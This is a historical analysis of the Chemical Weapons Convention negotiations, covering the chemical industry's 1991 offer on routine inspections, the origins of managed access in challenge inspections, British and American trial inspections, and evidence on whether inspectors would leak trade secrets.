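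The diplomats benefited as well. Greco found the regular meetings highly useful and thought the industry's involvement could produce balanced solutions and build support for the treaty at home. Pugwash workshops gave industry experts and negotiators another place to discuss problems that were not yet ready for formal talks. The workshops led to a 1991 study with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on how to verify thiodiglycol. Trapp credits the study with clarifying many technical issues.

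### The joint paper of June 1991

Between 24 and 27 June 1991, the main associations met the delegations in Geneva and submitted a joint paper on verifying that civilian plants were not making chemical weapons. They offered to accept randomised inspections at a much wider range of plants than the draft treaty covered. In return, they wanted procedures that would protect their secrets.

This was a large change for the CMA. When its board endorsed the treaty in October 1987, it opposed expanding the planned checks on civilian industry and argued that a foolproof routine system was not feasible. By 1991 the association was asking for more inspections, though on its own terms.

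One reason may be that more plants were going to be covered anyway, while the associations could still try to influence what happened inside each one. Sweden had proposed choosing plants by the processes they used, and its nine processes covered a very large part of the chemical industry. Its plan would also have treated an entire plant site as a single facility, which Greco thought would make secrets harder to protect. At a private meeting in early May 1991, the Australian ambassador to the talks, Paul O'Sullivan, said governments would probably adopt something like the Swedish approach to civilian industry, according to *Confidential Conference Notes* (1991). The joint paper followed seven weeks later.

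Wider coverage also had advantages for large Western companies. Many of them handled scheduled chemicals and would be inspected either way. Under the existing draft, a competitor that made similar products without using any scheduled chemical would face no routine inspections. A broader scheme would put that competitor under the same rules, whether it was a small firm in New Jersey or a state-owned plant in Asia.

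It could also mean fewer visits to each plant. Suppose the OPCW could make 300 visits a year to American factories. If it could inspect only the 300 or so plants that declared Schedule 2 chemicals, each could expect a visit every year. If it chose at random from a pool that also included the 10,000 or more plants that make other organic chemicals, each could expect a visit about once in 34 years. In practice, inspectors would visit the riskier plants more often than that, but spreading the same number of visits over more factories would still mean fewer visits to those already on the list.

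The offer would have been a weak way to catch cheating. By the same arithmetic, a government making nerve agent at one of those 10,300 plants would run about a 3 percent risk of a visit in any year and about a 26 percent risk over ten years, and a visit might still find nothing. The offer was still better than the existing draft, under which most of those plants had no chance of being visited.

Smaller companies had less to gain. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the treaty's reporting duties to add only marginally to a large firm's paperwork but to be a proportionately heavier burden on a small one. A multinational already had lawyers and compliance staff who could prepare for inspectors, while a specialist with one plant might have to hire them. So the large companies wanted to share the burden with firms that were mostly less able to carry it.

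Broad routine coverage could also protect companies from challenge inspections, which amounted to a public accusation and were much worse for a manufacturer than a randomly chosen visit under known rules. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that routine inspections would largely remove the need for challenges at commercial chemical plants, since a government would be unlikely to waste one on a site that inspectors could already visit.

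In return, the associations wanted the set of protective procedures, which wide coverage made more important. Officials could perhaps negotiate facility agreements for a few hundred plants, but probably not for ten thousand. At most of the additional plants, the company would have to rely on general rules that applied everywhere. The joint paper's offer therefore conflicts less with CEFIC's position on ad hoc inspections than it seems to. A company can tolerate inspections at many more plants, including its own, if the inspectors' questions at each are few and predictable.

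### Why governments narrowed the offer

The US government and some developing countries did not want to go as far as the associations had offered, and they narrowed the scheme.

Developing countries had objected to ad hoc verification well before June 1991. In August 1990 Pakistan told the Conference on Disarmament that the existing procedures were adequate and that ad hoc verification could politicise the inspectorate by letting it begin "disguised challenge inspections", according to the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*. Pakistan did not accept that the idea needed more detailed discussion. Several non-aligned countries, including India and Brazil, had also warned that governments could abuse challenge inspections to embarrass a rival or gather intelligence.

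Random selection partly answers this objection, because no government picks the target. But inspectors could still gather intelligence after they arrive, and some developing countries also cited national security in opposing verification they found too intrusive. Countries with few listed chemicals but many ordinary chemical plants probably had a practical objection too, since they would have had little to declare under the old draft and a great deal under the wider one.

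American reluctance is more surprising, since the CMA was among the associations making the offer. Cost was probably one reason. Broad coverage would fall heavily on a country with so many chemical plants, and by late 1991 negotiators from several countries were worrying about the expense of routine inspections. Security was probably another reason. Greco saw the US administration becoming more inclined to seek a limited right to refuse challenge inspections, mainly to protect sensitive information at government and military sites. A government trying to limit challenge inspections had little reason to volunteer thousands of extra factories for routine ones, especially when some belonged to defence contractors.

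The US government had also been slow to decide what it wanted. Johan Molander, deputy head of the Swedish delegation, complained in *The Chemical Weapons Negotiation at a Critical Juncture* (1990) that the American negotiators lacked instructions on several important questions. The industry had settled its position on civilian plants by mid-1991, but it had no vote in the Geneva negotiations.

Negotiators were still working on the rules for chemical plants the following winter. When the committee's chairman circulated the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992) that June, industrial verification was a major issue in an overall compromise package. The treaty extended routine inspection to plants that handle no listed chemicals, but its 200-ton threshold exempted many small firms from the inspections that the large companies had been willing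 to share with them. A plant below the threshold could still be big enough to produce a dangerous quantity of nerve agent.

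## What governments wanted, and where managed access came from

The manufacturers bargained mainly over routine inspections, which covered plants that a state had declared. Governments argued harder over challenge inspections, because one state could use them to send inspectors to any site in another. The site might be a secret nerve-agent plant or a nuclear weapons store that had nothing to do with chemicals. Managed access, the rules that let the inspected side cover or limit what inspectors see, came mostly from governments' worries about places like the weapons store.

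### The argument for access anywhere

George Bush made the case for deep access on 18 April 1984, when he presented the American draft treaty in Geneva. The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984) contains his speech. Bush started from the failure of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which governments had signed while keeping their arsenals, and which gave nobody an effective way to check on them. Because chemical munitions and the plants that make them look so ordinary, he said, a country that gave up its weapons would need firm assurance that the others had:

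- destroyed all the stocks they declared
- destroyed all the production plants they declared
- declared all their stocks
- declared all their plants

Inspectors at declared sites could confirm the destruction. Bush called hidden stocks and plants "our most formidable challenge", and proposed an "open invitation" to address them. Each member would open all its military, government-owned and government-controlled facilities to international inspectors at short notice. In Bush's account, verification worked through "deterrence of violations through the risk of detection", so the inspectors would not have to find every hidden shell. He admitted that all governments have secrets and that this much openness "would come at a price", but said the United States was willing to accept that.

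The American draft did include one safeguard against frivolous requests, a five-member panel that would decide whether an inspection could go ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union would each have a seat, along with one Western, one socialist and one neutral or non-aligned country. Bernauer records that most delegations, from every political group, disliked the idea. They thought every country in the treaty should be able to start an inspection, and that a panel split evenly between East and West would often leave the decision to the one neutral or non-aligned country. By September 1989 the head of the American delegation was conceding that the panel had little support.

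The Soviet Union at first rejected much more than the panel. NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes* quotes the chief Soviet negotiator, Viktor Issraelyan, as saying that the draft had created "a number of major and hopeless tangles". After the Soviet reversal of August 1987, both superpowers supported mandatory inspections anywhere within 48 hours. The principle took its strongest form in a 1989 working paper, reprinted in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991). Under its text, a state could have an inspection carried out in another state "anywhere, at any time and without delay", with "no right of refusal". The reason was that a guilty government would be the most likely to refuse. But the paper recorded the state of discussion and did not bind anyone.

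Governments also disagreed about who should judge the result of an inspection. Western and socialist states thought the country that requested the inspection should decide whether there had been a violation, because its own security was at stake. Some non-aligned states wanted the planned Executive Council, a committee of member states, to decide. They argued that a violation would threaten every member. India and others also feared that two governments might agree to overlook a violation for political reasons.

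### Inspections without an accusation

West Germany, Britain and Sweden each proposed a way to look for undeclared production without accusing anyone.

Under the West German plan, each state would give the inspectorate a register of its chemical plants above a certain production capacity. The inspectorate would pick plants from the register at random, arrive at short notice and use portable instruments to test for listed chemicals that the plant should have declared. A visit would take only a few hours unless the team found something. The inspectorate could not act on tips from member states. Critics said that inspectors might visit thousands of irrelevant factories, and that a government could simply leave its weapons plant off the register.

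Britain's plan allowed a member state to choose a civil or military site for inspection without alleging a violation. Quotas would limit how many inspections each state had to accept, and perhaps how many it could request. Britain modelled the plan on the 1986 Stockholm agreement on military confidence-building in Europe. Suspicious sites would get more attention than under random selection, but several delegations thought the British had reinvented the challenge inspection and added, in Bernauer's phrase, "a touch of routine".

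Both plans failed because random visits would rarely find anything and a visit to a suspicious site implied an accusation, whatever the treaty called it.

Sweden's process-based plan, submitted in February 1991, would have replaced both the separate rules for declared plants and the extra visits with a single system. Sweden could accept the wide exposure this involved partly because it, like some other delegations, thought the confidentiality problem was exaggerated. These delegations believed a treaty could protect most secrets by requiring only the information needed for verification.

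Only the British plan covered military sites, and even under that plan a state could have used up its quota. The American draft set no quota on challenge inspections, so the governments with the most to hide concentrated on them.

### Why some governments wanted limits

Argentina, Yugoslavia and China shared India and Brazil's fear that rivals would abuse challenge inspections, but none of these countries explained it in much detail. Bernauer suggests that they may have been protecting their industries or armed forces, or worried about a hostile neighbour. He also notes that Argentina, Brazil and India, which repeatedly raised the subject of confidential information, were developing nuclear reprocessing plants as well as chemical industries. A chemical weapons inspection at a reprocessing plant could reveal a good deal about a country's nuclear programme, and the draft rules let the state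 requesting the inspection send its own observer.

Distrust of the treaty as a whole made these fears worse. Ahmad Kamal (1989), Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva, wrote in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* that developing countries' greatest fear was of a treaty that divided the world into "responsible" developed countries, whose interests would be protected, and the "irresponsible" rest, who would merely accept the rules. Challenge inspections could easily look like part of the same arrangement, though Kamal was not writing about them. The states with the best satellites and spies would find it easiest to request an inspection, and they did not want to reveal their sources when they did. A poorer country might therefore have to admit inspectors because of evidence it could not examine.

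Delegations suggested several penalties for abuse. The Soviet Union proposed compensating the victims, though it defined neither abuse nor the form of payment. Another option was to charge the requesting state for any inspection that found no violation, much as the 1967 treaty on a nuclear-free Latin America did. That would have discouraged honest requests too, especially from poor countries, because an inspection can miss a real weapon. Many observers thought fear of retaliation would work better than any formal penalty, since a country that made a frivolous request might soon face an inspection itself.

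The Western powers also had secrets, and they had protected them in other treaties more carefully than Bush's speech might suggest. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States accepted permanent monitoring at the gates of missile plants but, as Greco notes, refused more intrusive inspection of production on national security grounds. Britain and France rejected monitoring of weapons production under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. That treaty also let a state refuse a challenge inspection if it gave "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no forbidden equipment.

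A chemical challenge inspection could reach much further. Graham Cooper, technical adviser to the British delegation, listed some of the places another state might ask to inspect: an ammunition depot, a nuclear missile assembly plant, a communications facility and a military command complex. Some of these might be so secret that the government did not acknowledge them. But Cooper pointed out that once another state had asked to inspect a site, the government could not plausibly deny that it existed.

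### Alternative measures

In 1986 Britain proposed a compromise that would let the inspected state, in exceptional cases, offer "alternative measures" instead of full access. Inspectors might observe a building from outside, take samples around it, use remote sensors or enter only part of it.

Britain's 1986 proposal helped to break the deadlock with the Soviet Union, which had wanted the inspected state to have the final say. In a parliamentary answer recorded in Hansard in early 1989, the British minister William Waldegrave said that the version of challenge inspection under discussion in Geneva was "largely drawn" from that proposal. This gave Britain too much credit. The idea of mandatory inspection anywhere was American, and when the Soviet Union changed its position in 1987, it accepted more intrusive inspections than Britain had suggested.

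Alternative measures could have let the inspected state hide the entire inside of a building. The state would still have had to demonstrate that it was complying, but with only evidence from outside, it might have struggled to do so even if it was innocent. Samples of soil or waste water might show that a plant had been making nerve agent, but they would reveal little about sealed shells in a bunker. Sweden wanted the inspected state to bring inspectors to the site whatever else it offered.

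The proposal also left open who would decide if the two sides disagreed. The working paper from 1989 gave them 24 hours to agree on a substitute for full access. It did not settle whether the host had to convince the inspectors, the state that had requested the inspection, or both. If they failed to agree, there were several possible outcomes:

- The inspection would go ahead as requested.
- The team would proceed as it thought necessary within its mandate.
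- The team would decide what to do.
- The team would follow guidelines from the head of the inspectorate.

Some non-aligned countries preferred to send the dispute to the Executive Council. Other delegations feared that the council would delay or decide on political grounds, giving the inspected state time to remove the evidence. The 1991 report still listed all four outcomes without choosing among them.

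### Managed access, step by step

The United States did not support the British proposal and suggested managed access instead. With alternative measures, the host could offer a substitute for letting inspectors in. Under managed access, inspectors would normally go in and negotiate with the host over what they could see.

Britain then did much of the work of finding out how this could be done. In June 1989 Waldegrave told Parliament that Britain was holding a "comprehensive programme" of trial challenge inspections at military facilities and was, as far as the government knew, the first country to do so (Hansard 1989). The early trials went badly. Cooper describes inspectors fighting inch by inch for access to a building that turned out to be empty. They became more suspicious and demanded more. Britain responded with "random selective access", in which the host limits how much the inspectors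 may see and the inspectors choose which parts.

The British tried it at a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons. The hosts let the inspectors choose 20 percent of the visible storage bunkers to enter. The inspectors waited while staff covered sensitive features inside those bunkers, and someone checked the staff on their way in and out to make sure they weren't removing anything. The inspectors could not work out how many weapons the station held, because they never saw most of the bunkers. The hosts could not have known in advance which bunkers to clear.

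At a site that designed and made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided one especially sensitive building into about forty zones. The boundaries did not always follow the walls, which made it harder to work out the building's layout and purpose. The inspectors could again choose up to 20 percent of the zones to inspect. Staff covered equipment inside the zones, but each covered object or area had to be too small to hide anything relevant to chemical weapons. In the most sensitive zones, the hosts divided the space further and let the inspectors choose again. One of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist, which made this a fairly demanding test of the covers.

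Random selective access is good at ruling out a large store of chemical weapons but poor at ruling out a small one, although Cooper thought the free choice of zones practically ruled out weapons in any of them. If a government had hidden weapons in just one of forty zones, inspectors who chose eight would have a 20 percent chance of choosing it. With weapons in five zones, their chance of choosing at least one would be about 69 percent, and with weapons in ten zones it would be about 92 percent. A one-in-five chance of exposure might still deter a government, as Bush had argued, but the inspectors could not honestly report that the building was free of chemical weapons.

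Much of the method depended on preparation. Cooper advised governments to work out the "irreducible minimum" that they had to hide at each sensitive site. They could start with a more restrictive offer and give way in steps until they reached that minimum. He also recommended being helpful, partly because satisfied inspectors would leave sooner and so learn less.

East Germany proposed carrying out the inspection in stages, each more intrusive than the last. Whether the team moved to the next stage would depend on what it had found so far. It might, for example, look at a building from outside, then sample its drains, and enter only if those steps left a doubt. If the host satisfied the inspectors at one stage, it could keep secret whatever the later stages would have revealed. This would work well for an innocent, cooperative host, but a careful cheat would put most effort into making the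 early stages look clean. Greco noted that both staging and managed access required inspectors to have some flexibility in their mandate and plan.

By August 1991 the draft treaty combined several of these ideas. The Conference on Disarmament's text told inspectors to begin, where possible, with the least intrusive procedures they found acceptable, and to go further only as they considered necessary. The host could suggest changes to the inspection plan, but the team had "full discretion" over whether to accept them. The host could also:

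- lock sensitive papers in safes
- cover displays and equipment, such as computers and electronic systems
- log off computers and turn off devices that displayed data

None of this was to interfere with the inspection, and the inspectors kept the right to examine the whole site, including covered objects. The host had to satisfy the team that anything it covered or closed off had not been "designed, constructed or used" for the activity named in the request. It might do this by lifting part of a cover or letting the team look into a room from the doorway. Delegations had not yet agreed on those methods, or on what would happen if the inspectors remained unconvinced.

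### The 1991 paper on the perimeter

On 15 July 1991 Australia, Britain, Japan and the United States submitted a joint paper with their own recommended text for challenge inspections. About three weeks earlier, manufacturers had offered to open more plants in their joint paper on routine inspections. The four governments, by contrast, wanted more control over where inspectors could go.

According to Greco, the paper required the inspected state and the inspectors to agree on the site's perimeter before the inspection, and no perimeter could be final without the inspected state's approval. In the main draft, the state that requested the inspection defined the site by giving map coordinates to the nearest second, or roughly thirty metres on the ground.

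This provision could matter more than any rule about covering equipment. Suppose a government suspected that one building on a large air base contained nerve agent. Under the main draft, it could give coordinates that included the building, and the host would then have to show that whatever it covered inside was innocent. Under the joint paper, the host could reject any perimeter that included the building, and its general duty to demonstrate compliance would be hard to enforce where inspectors could not go. Critics of the paper objected to this provision most, with good reason, because it came close to restoring the right of refusal that the United States had spent years trying to exclude.

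The paper fits the shift Greco described in the American position towards a limited right of refusal to protect military secrets. The Soviet concession had probably made the risk to those secrets seem more real. In 1984 the United States could offer to open its military sites knowing that the Soviet Union was likely to reject the idea, but by 1991 Soviet inspectors might come.

Britain's support for the paper is harder to explain, because it had concluded from its own trials that inspectors could do their work without learning secrets, even at nuclear weapons sites. It may have wanted to keep the United States committed to challenge inspection, even in a weak form.

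### Did the industry win managed access?

The Office of Technology Assessment judged that shielding national security information had been a much greater problem in the talks than protecting trade secrets. This suggests that managed access did not come mainly from the chemical industry, although companies had an obvious use for it and their associations had advised the negotiators for years. Industry people advised on the Office's study, and they had no obvious reason to play down their own influence.

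The dates support that judgement. Britain had proposed alternative measures, and the Soviet Union had accepted mandatory challenge inspections, before the CMA adopted its formal policy on the treaty or CEFIC declared its support. The British trials also began with the armed forces. CBW Events' document catalogue, *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*, lists a British analysis of practice inspections at government facilities in July 1990. The British paper on civil chemical plants followed in June 1991, by which time the negotiators had been discussing managed access for years.

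The wording of the draft also suggests that managed access came mainly from military concerns. Its list of protective measures matches Cooper's account of how to handle sensitive military sites almost phrase for phrase, regardless of which came first. The provision about lifting part of a cover closely resembles the 1987 missile treaty, which let a host show that an object was not a banned missile by partly uncovering, measuring or weighing it. American and Soviet negotiators had reportedly drawn on that treaty when they worked out joint procedures for challenge inspections in 1989. The measures would be useful in a factory too, since turning off data displays could hide the temperature of a reactor. But the list did not mention catalysts, yields or customer records, which manufacturers most wanted to protect.

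Taken alone, Bernauer's account from the end of 1989 would suggest that companies mattered much more than the military. He treated the loss of commercial information as one of the two main objections to intrusive verification, and said that delegates mentioned military secrets only "occasionally". He also linked the growing attention to confidentiality with the Western chemical industry's involvement after 1986 and 1987.

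The two accounts mostly describe different periods and different kinds of inspection. Bernauer wrote before the 1991 dispute over the perimeter, while the Office of Technology Assessment could look back over the whole negotiation. Greco confirms that national security stayed in the background for some time before it became prominent. Commercial secrets also dominated the discussion of routine inspections, which went to chemical plants, while military secrets mattered most for challenge inspections, which could go anywhere. Governments may also have been more comfortable talking about trade secrets, because a delegate who dwells on secret military sites invites questions about them.

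So the manufacturers were probably not the reason the treaty included managed access, though they benefited from it and may have helped refine it. Their influence is easier to see in the general rules on confidential information. France proposed a separate annex on confidentiality in 1989, after the Western industry associations had taken up the issue. Negotiators recognised that the same treaty language could protect both commercial and state secrets, which gave companies and defence ministries a reason to support each other. Secrecy claims that served both were much harder to dismiss as business self-interest.

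Borrowing a military method had a disadvantage for verification in factories. At a nuclear weapons store, the information the host wants to protect is usually separate from the evidence inspectors need, so the host can hide a bomb's design and still let inspectors establish that the bomb contains no nerve agent. In a chemical plant, the same information may be both secret and evidence, as process yields are.

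## Would inspectors carry away trade secrets? The trial inspections and the record

The two sides first disagreed about a factual question, whether inspectors would leave a factory with its trade secrets. American manufacturers thought the danger was serious, while Sweden and some other delegations thought it was exaggerated. To find out, governments held trial inspections, in which a team tested the draft rules at a real site. They had held more than 40 by about 1991.

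### The engineer at Luling

The most direct test came in the third American trial, at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana. The inspection team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know how the plant worked. The organisers asked the engineer to act as a spy and find out how much useful proprietary information an inspector could collect. Greco cites the Luling trial as one of two American trials of East Germany's idea of inspecting in stages.

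The engineer looked over the equipment and audited the plant's records. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, this revealed enough about the production process to save a competitor significant development time and money, though the Office gave no dollar figure.

It also warned that this might be a worst case. The engineer could concentrate on spying for two and a half days, had none of an inspector's normal duties, and was supervised less closely than the rest of the team. A real inspector would have to check equipment and write a report, usually with a company escort nearby.

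In one way, though, the engineer had a harder job than a real spy. An industrial security specialist told the Office that an inspector who meant to spy would arrive knowing a great deal about the plant, with a list of specific questions. A rival that already makes the same product may need only one temperature or the name of one catalyst. The Luling engineer had to work out the process without such knowledge, but as a Monsanto employee presumably knew the company's habits and record-keeping better than an outsider would.

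The engineer in the trial both examined the equipment and read the records, so the result does not show which was the main source of what the engineer learned about the process. If it was mostly the records, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) had good reason to want limits on audits. But closing the records would have hampered honest inspectors without stopping a spy if most of the information came from the equipment. A second engineer without access to the records could have settled this.

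The Luling trial showed that a trained person with good access can learn something valuable within days, but it could not show how often a real inspector would try to.

### Drawings in a locked container

The United States (1990) had reported on its second trial in June of the previous year. The trial tested a way to keep documents at the plant. The host company installed a locked container there for the sensitive drawings and papers that inspectors would need again on later visits. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches to write their report, but no confidential drawings, piping diagrams or descriptions of operating procedures.

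This was a simple answer to one of the industry's worries, that detailed descriptions of American plants would pile up in The Hague. Documents kept in Louisiana or Texas could not leak from an office there. But the container would not have stopped the Luling engineer, who left knowing the results. The sketches and calculations that the inspectors kept might also have interested a competitor, depending on what was in them.

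The CMA also "test drove" the treaty in seven full trial inspections at chemical facilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC* (1997), a White House fact sheet from the ratification debate. The CMA's president, Fred Webber, told senators that the industry had put the inspection rules through "live-fire tests over and over again". The fact sheet concludes that the protections against industrial espionage are strong, but gives no results for any of the seven trials. Some of them may have been exercises that the US government reported to Geneva, since CMA members hosted government trials.

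The count is still some evidence, because the CMA vouched for it after years of warning about espionage. If its own trials had gone badly, it would have had reason to demand more changes or withdraw its support. Instead it told the Senate that the treaty was no threat to American business. But by then the CMA was campaigning for ratification, and the White House was unlikely to publish a trial that had embarrassed it.

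### Six British trials at government sites

Britain completed six practice challenge inspections at government-owned sites over two years. The defence minister Archie Hamilton told Parliament that the inspections were meant to test whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its national security, particularly at sensitive sites (Hansard 1990). The United Kingdom's *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990) had reported the results in Geneva that July. The main conclusion was that Britain could allow some strictly controlled access inside any site, however sensitive.

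These trials were more extensive than any Britain later held in factories, and they included sites with nuclear weapons. But they are indirect evidence about trade secrets, because in a factory the information a company wants to protect is often the same information inspectors need to see. The British government therefore decided to test whether its methods would work in the chemical industry.

### Two British chemical plants

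In January and April 1991, the British held one full practice challenge inspection at a large plant that made many products in batches, and made a follow-up visit to a smaller plant with a dedicated production line. They were unusually candid about what went wrong in their report to the Conference on Disarmament that June.

Five inspectors and a sampling team of three took part in the full inspection. Nine people from the government and the company received them. Both sides had agreed to limit the exercise to one production area, which took two days to inspect. The British estimated that the whole site would have taken seven days.

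The inspectors found a chemical plant harder to judge than a military base because they were "surrounded by chemistry". A tank of an unexplained phosphorus compound is suspicious on an airfield, but in a chemical plant it may be an ordinary raw material. Inspectors at a plant therefore need more detail about what is on the site and why, and that detail is more likely to be commercially sensitive. The British thought a precise accusation would help both sides. If the state requesting the inspection named the nerve agent it suspected the plant of making, and where, the inspectors could concentrate on that and leave much of the rest alone.

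The company and the inspectors had two disputes. One was over how to document the use of a Schedule 3 chemical. The company at first offered only computer printouts, which the inspectors did not find very convincing, especially when the printouts came from an office away from the production line. The inspectors thought handwritten originals and delivery invoices would be harder to fake. In the end they picked a month, a week and some batch numbers at random, and the company showed that its records for them were consistent with each other. It also had to disclose some information about the raw materials.

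This compromise used the same random selective access for paperwork as for the weapons bunkers. A company that wanted to cheat could not know which files inspectors would pick, so it would have to falsify all of them. The British thought keeping a second, false set of records for a whole plant would take considerable effort.

They also doubted the value of comparing raw materials going in with products coming out, the calculation that companies most disliked. A plant could divert a small percentage of a chemical and still show figures that looked legitimate. At a plant that consumes 500 tons of thiodiglycol a year, an unexplained loss of 2 percent would be unremarkable, but it amounts to 10 tons of a chemical one step from mustard agent. The British suggested that inspectors would do better to check whether different kinds of records agreed, including maintenance, safety and laboratory quality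 control records.

That finding eases one conflict between inspection and secrecy. If comparing inputs with outputs catches only large diversions, inspectors lose less when a company withholds its exact yield. They would instead need to see a wider range of files, though only for the periods they had chosen, and a determined spy might still find something useful in a maintenance log.

The other dispute was about samples. The inspectors used the plant's process flow charts to follow one product down the line and choose the best places to sample. The company objected to two of these places. It feared that a detailed analysis would identify the components of the reaction, and that a competitor could use them to work out how the reaction proceeded. The inspectors let the company analyse the samples in its own laboratory while they watched closely.

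An honest company could easily accept this arrangement, but a dishonest one would be using its own chemists, instruments and methods, so the arrangement would depend on inspectors noticing any trick. The British also suggested testing only for particular elements, such as phosphorus and sulphur, which many classic warfare agents contain. Such tests would reveal much less about a commercial process. But the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that some known agents, including lewisite and the nitrogen mustards, contain neither element, while many pesticides contain one or both. The British acknowledged that the method might not work in every case.

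Overall, the inspectors did not find commercial secrecy a major obstacle to their assessment, and the British concluded that companies could give inspectors extensive access and still protect their secrets. The British also admitted that a violation might be harder to detect at a chemical site than at a military one, though a violator would still run a significant risk of being caught.

The British and Luling results seem to contradict each other because the two trials measured different things. The British tested whether a company could satisfy inspectors while withholding its most sensitive information, and found that it could. Their report does not mention anyone trying to reconstruct the process from what the company released. The Luling organisers measured what one person could learn, with fewer of the restraints that the British company used. The British report notes that companies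 may worry about information steadily accumulating during an inspection, which a test that settles one dispute at a time would not detect.

### The limits of rehearsing

Many other countries held trials. The German Democratic Republic's *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990) reached Geneva in June, and the Czech and Slovak Federal Republic's *Report on a trial challenge inspection at a chemical facility* (1990) followed in July. Over the next year or so, delegations submitted thirteen more reports, according to a list by the Conference on Disarmament. Iran, New Zealand and Spain each wrote one, and Poland and the Soviet Union wrote one together.

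The trials were probably better at finding practical problems than at measuring the risk of espionage. The British, for example, learned that samplers needed their own safety training and that an inspection could disrupt deliveries. Hosts had agreed to the trials and had time to prepare, which probably favoured large, well-organised companies. The inspectors usually had no reason to steal anything, and a trial could not reproduce a multinational team in which one member secretly worked for a competitor. The governments that wrote the reports were also negotiating the treaty.

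### The 1992 espionage survey

The manufacturers' fears had some basis. Rohm and Haas, a Philadelphia chemical company, spent more than five years investigating the theft of a secret formula for latex paint. The investigation led to an Australian competitor that was copying the product "molecule for molecule". A writer on economic espionage, quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, described foreign companies paying consultants hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to follow the American industry's technology. One common method was to fly over plants under construction.

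In 1992 a committee of the American Society for Industrial Security tried to measure the problem with a survey of 5,000 companies in many industries. Only 246 replied, anonymously, and 11 of those were chemical companies. The Office of Technology Assessment reported the results for the chemical industry alongside some for the whole survey:

| | Chemical companies | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
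| Replies | 11 | 246 |
| Share reporting attempts to take proprietary information | 73 percent (8 companies) | 49 percent |
| Share of incidents involving current or former employees | 37 percent | 58 percent |

The eight chemical companies reported 21 incidents. They put a cost on only six, totaling $86.25 million, and did not explain how they calculated it. Thieves most often took customer lists, prices and information about manufacturing processes. Foreign companies or governments were involved in 35 percent of the chemical incidents. Across all industries, the number of incidents had risen by 280 percent since a similar survey in 1985.

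These figures are weak evidence of how common espionage was. Fewer than 5 percent of the companies replied, and a company that had lost secrets had more reason to fill in the questionnaire. If spies had targeted only 500 of the 5,000 companies, or 10 percent, and about 24 percent of those companies had replied but only about 3 percent of the others, the results would have been roughly the same, with half the respondents reporting an attempt.

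The chemical figure also comes from only 11 companies. Even if they had been a random sample, eight positive answers out of 11 would be compatible with a true rate of about 40 to 94 percent.

The survey was also biased toward undercounting, because companies could not report thefts they had not noticed. The rise since 1985 is a little more informative than the percentages, because the earlier survey probably had similar problems. But the rise may only reflect companies becoming more alert to spying.

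The survey could support either side's argument. A high level of espionage would mean that someone was willing to pay for chemical secrets, so a corrupt inspector could find a buyer. But it would also mean that the buyer already had other ways of getting them. The chemical companies were reporting wiretaps, electronic surveillance and disloyal employees before any treaty inspector had entered an American plant.

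### What an inspection would add

The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the treaty would probably add "only marginally" to foreign spying, because anyone who wanted secrets had other ways of getting them. To use an inspection to steal from a particular plant, a company or government would have to get its agent hired as an inspector and assigned to the right team. The agent would then have to know what to look for and where to find it, and stay within the agreed limits of the inspection. Hiring, bribing or blackmailing an employee of the plant would almost certainly be easier.

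Such an agent might wait a long time to see a particular plant. According to Manley's *Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A reflective review* (2002), the OPCW came to employ about 200 inspectors and expected to visit most Schedule 2 plants up to three times in ten years. If the OPCW picked teams of eight at random, an agent would have a 4 percent chance of joining any one visit and about a 12 percent chance of joining at least one of three, while an employee would be at the plant every day.

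This reasoning is convincing for a spy with one target. It is weaker for a government that would welcome any useful secret from any plant, since its agent could learn something on almost every visit. It does not cover an honest recruit who happens to notice something valuable and is tempted to sell it to a former employer, a possibility the Office also considered. No one would need to plant or bribe such an inspector in advance, so the comparison with bribing an employee does not help much.

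Trade secrets could also leave a plant through the inspectors' instruments. Some analysts imagined a device with a hidden memory chip that stored all the raw data from a sample, so that someone could later identify the proprietary ingredients. The Office suggested that no such memory leave a site without the plant's approval, and that the inspected state check the equipment before the team brought it in.

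The judgement also depended on preparation, and the Office recommended a lot of it. Companies could, for example, plan a route that avoided unrelated work and train senior managers as escorts. Some measures cost very little. Tape over a gauge might work as well as an expensive shroud, and staff could move an object to another room or turn it around.

"Marginally" also describes an average across a whole industry. A company like Monsanto could tolerate one more source of leaks among many. A small specialist firm might never have attracted a foreign spy before, and was less likely to have managers to spare for escort training. The Office's overall judgement was probably right, but it was less reassuring for such firms than for the members of the CMA.

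### The nuclear inspectors' record

The best available precedent was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose record had reassured the CMA. Western Europe and Japan were deeply concerned about their commercial secrets when the agency was founded, but by 1993, after decades of inspections, nobody had lodged a complaint that it had compromised any. The Office of Technology Assessment's source for this was a personal communication from Lawrence Scheinman, a Cornell scholar of nuclear safeguards who sat on its advisory panel.

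Greco gave a slightly less favorable account in 1991, writing that cases of alleged misconduct by the agency's staff had been "few and not very significant". Both accounts can be true if none of the allegations involved a formal complaint about trade secrets.

The agency's rules have probably helped to prevent leaks. Its staff may not disclose industrial secrets, and only those responsible for inspecting a plant have access to its file. Under the standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, the state must approve each inspector and may send its own people with the team. Greco and the Office of Technology Assessment both reported growing pressure on the agency to disclose more about its work, which suggests that it was not known for leaking.

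But the nuclear inspectors had an easier job. They mostly tracked plutonium, uranium and thorium, whose radioactivity makes them easy to detect, and they relied on checking records and weighing what went in and out. Until shortly before 1993 they had visited only declared sites. Chemical inspectors would have to deal with a very large number of substances and ask more questions about how a plant worked. Scheinman himself expected companies to be more sensitive about chemical inspections, because the world chemical market was more competitive.

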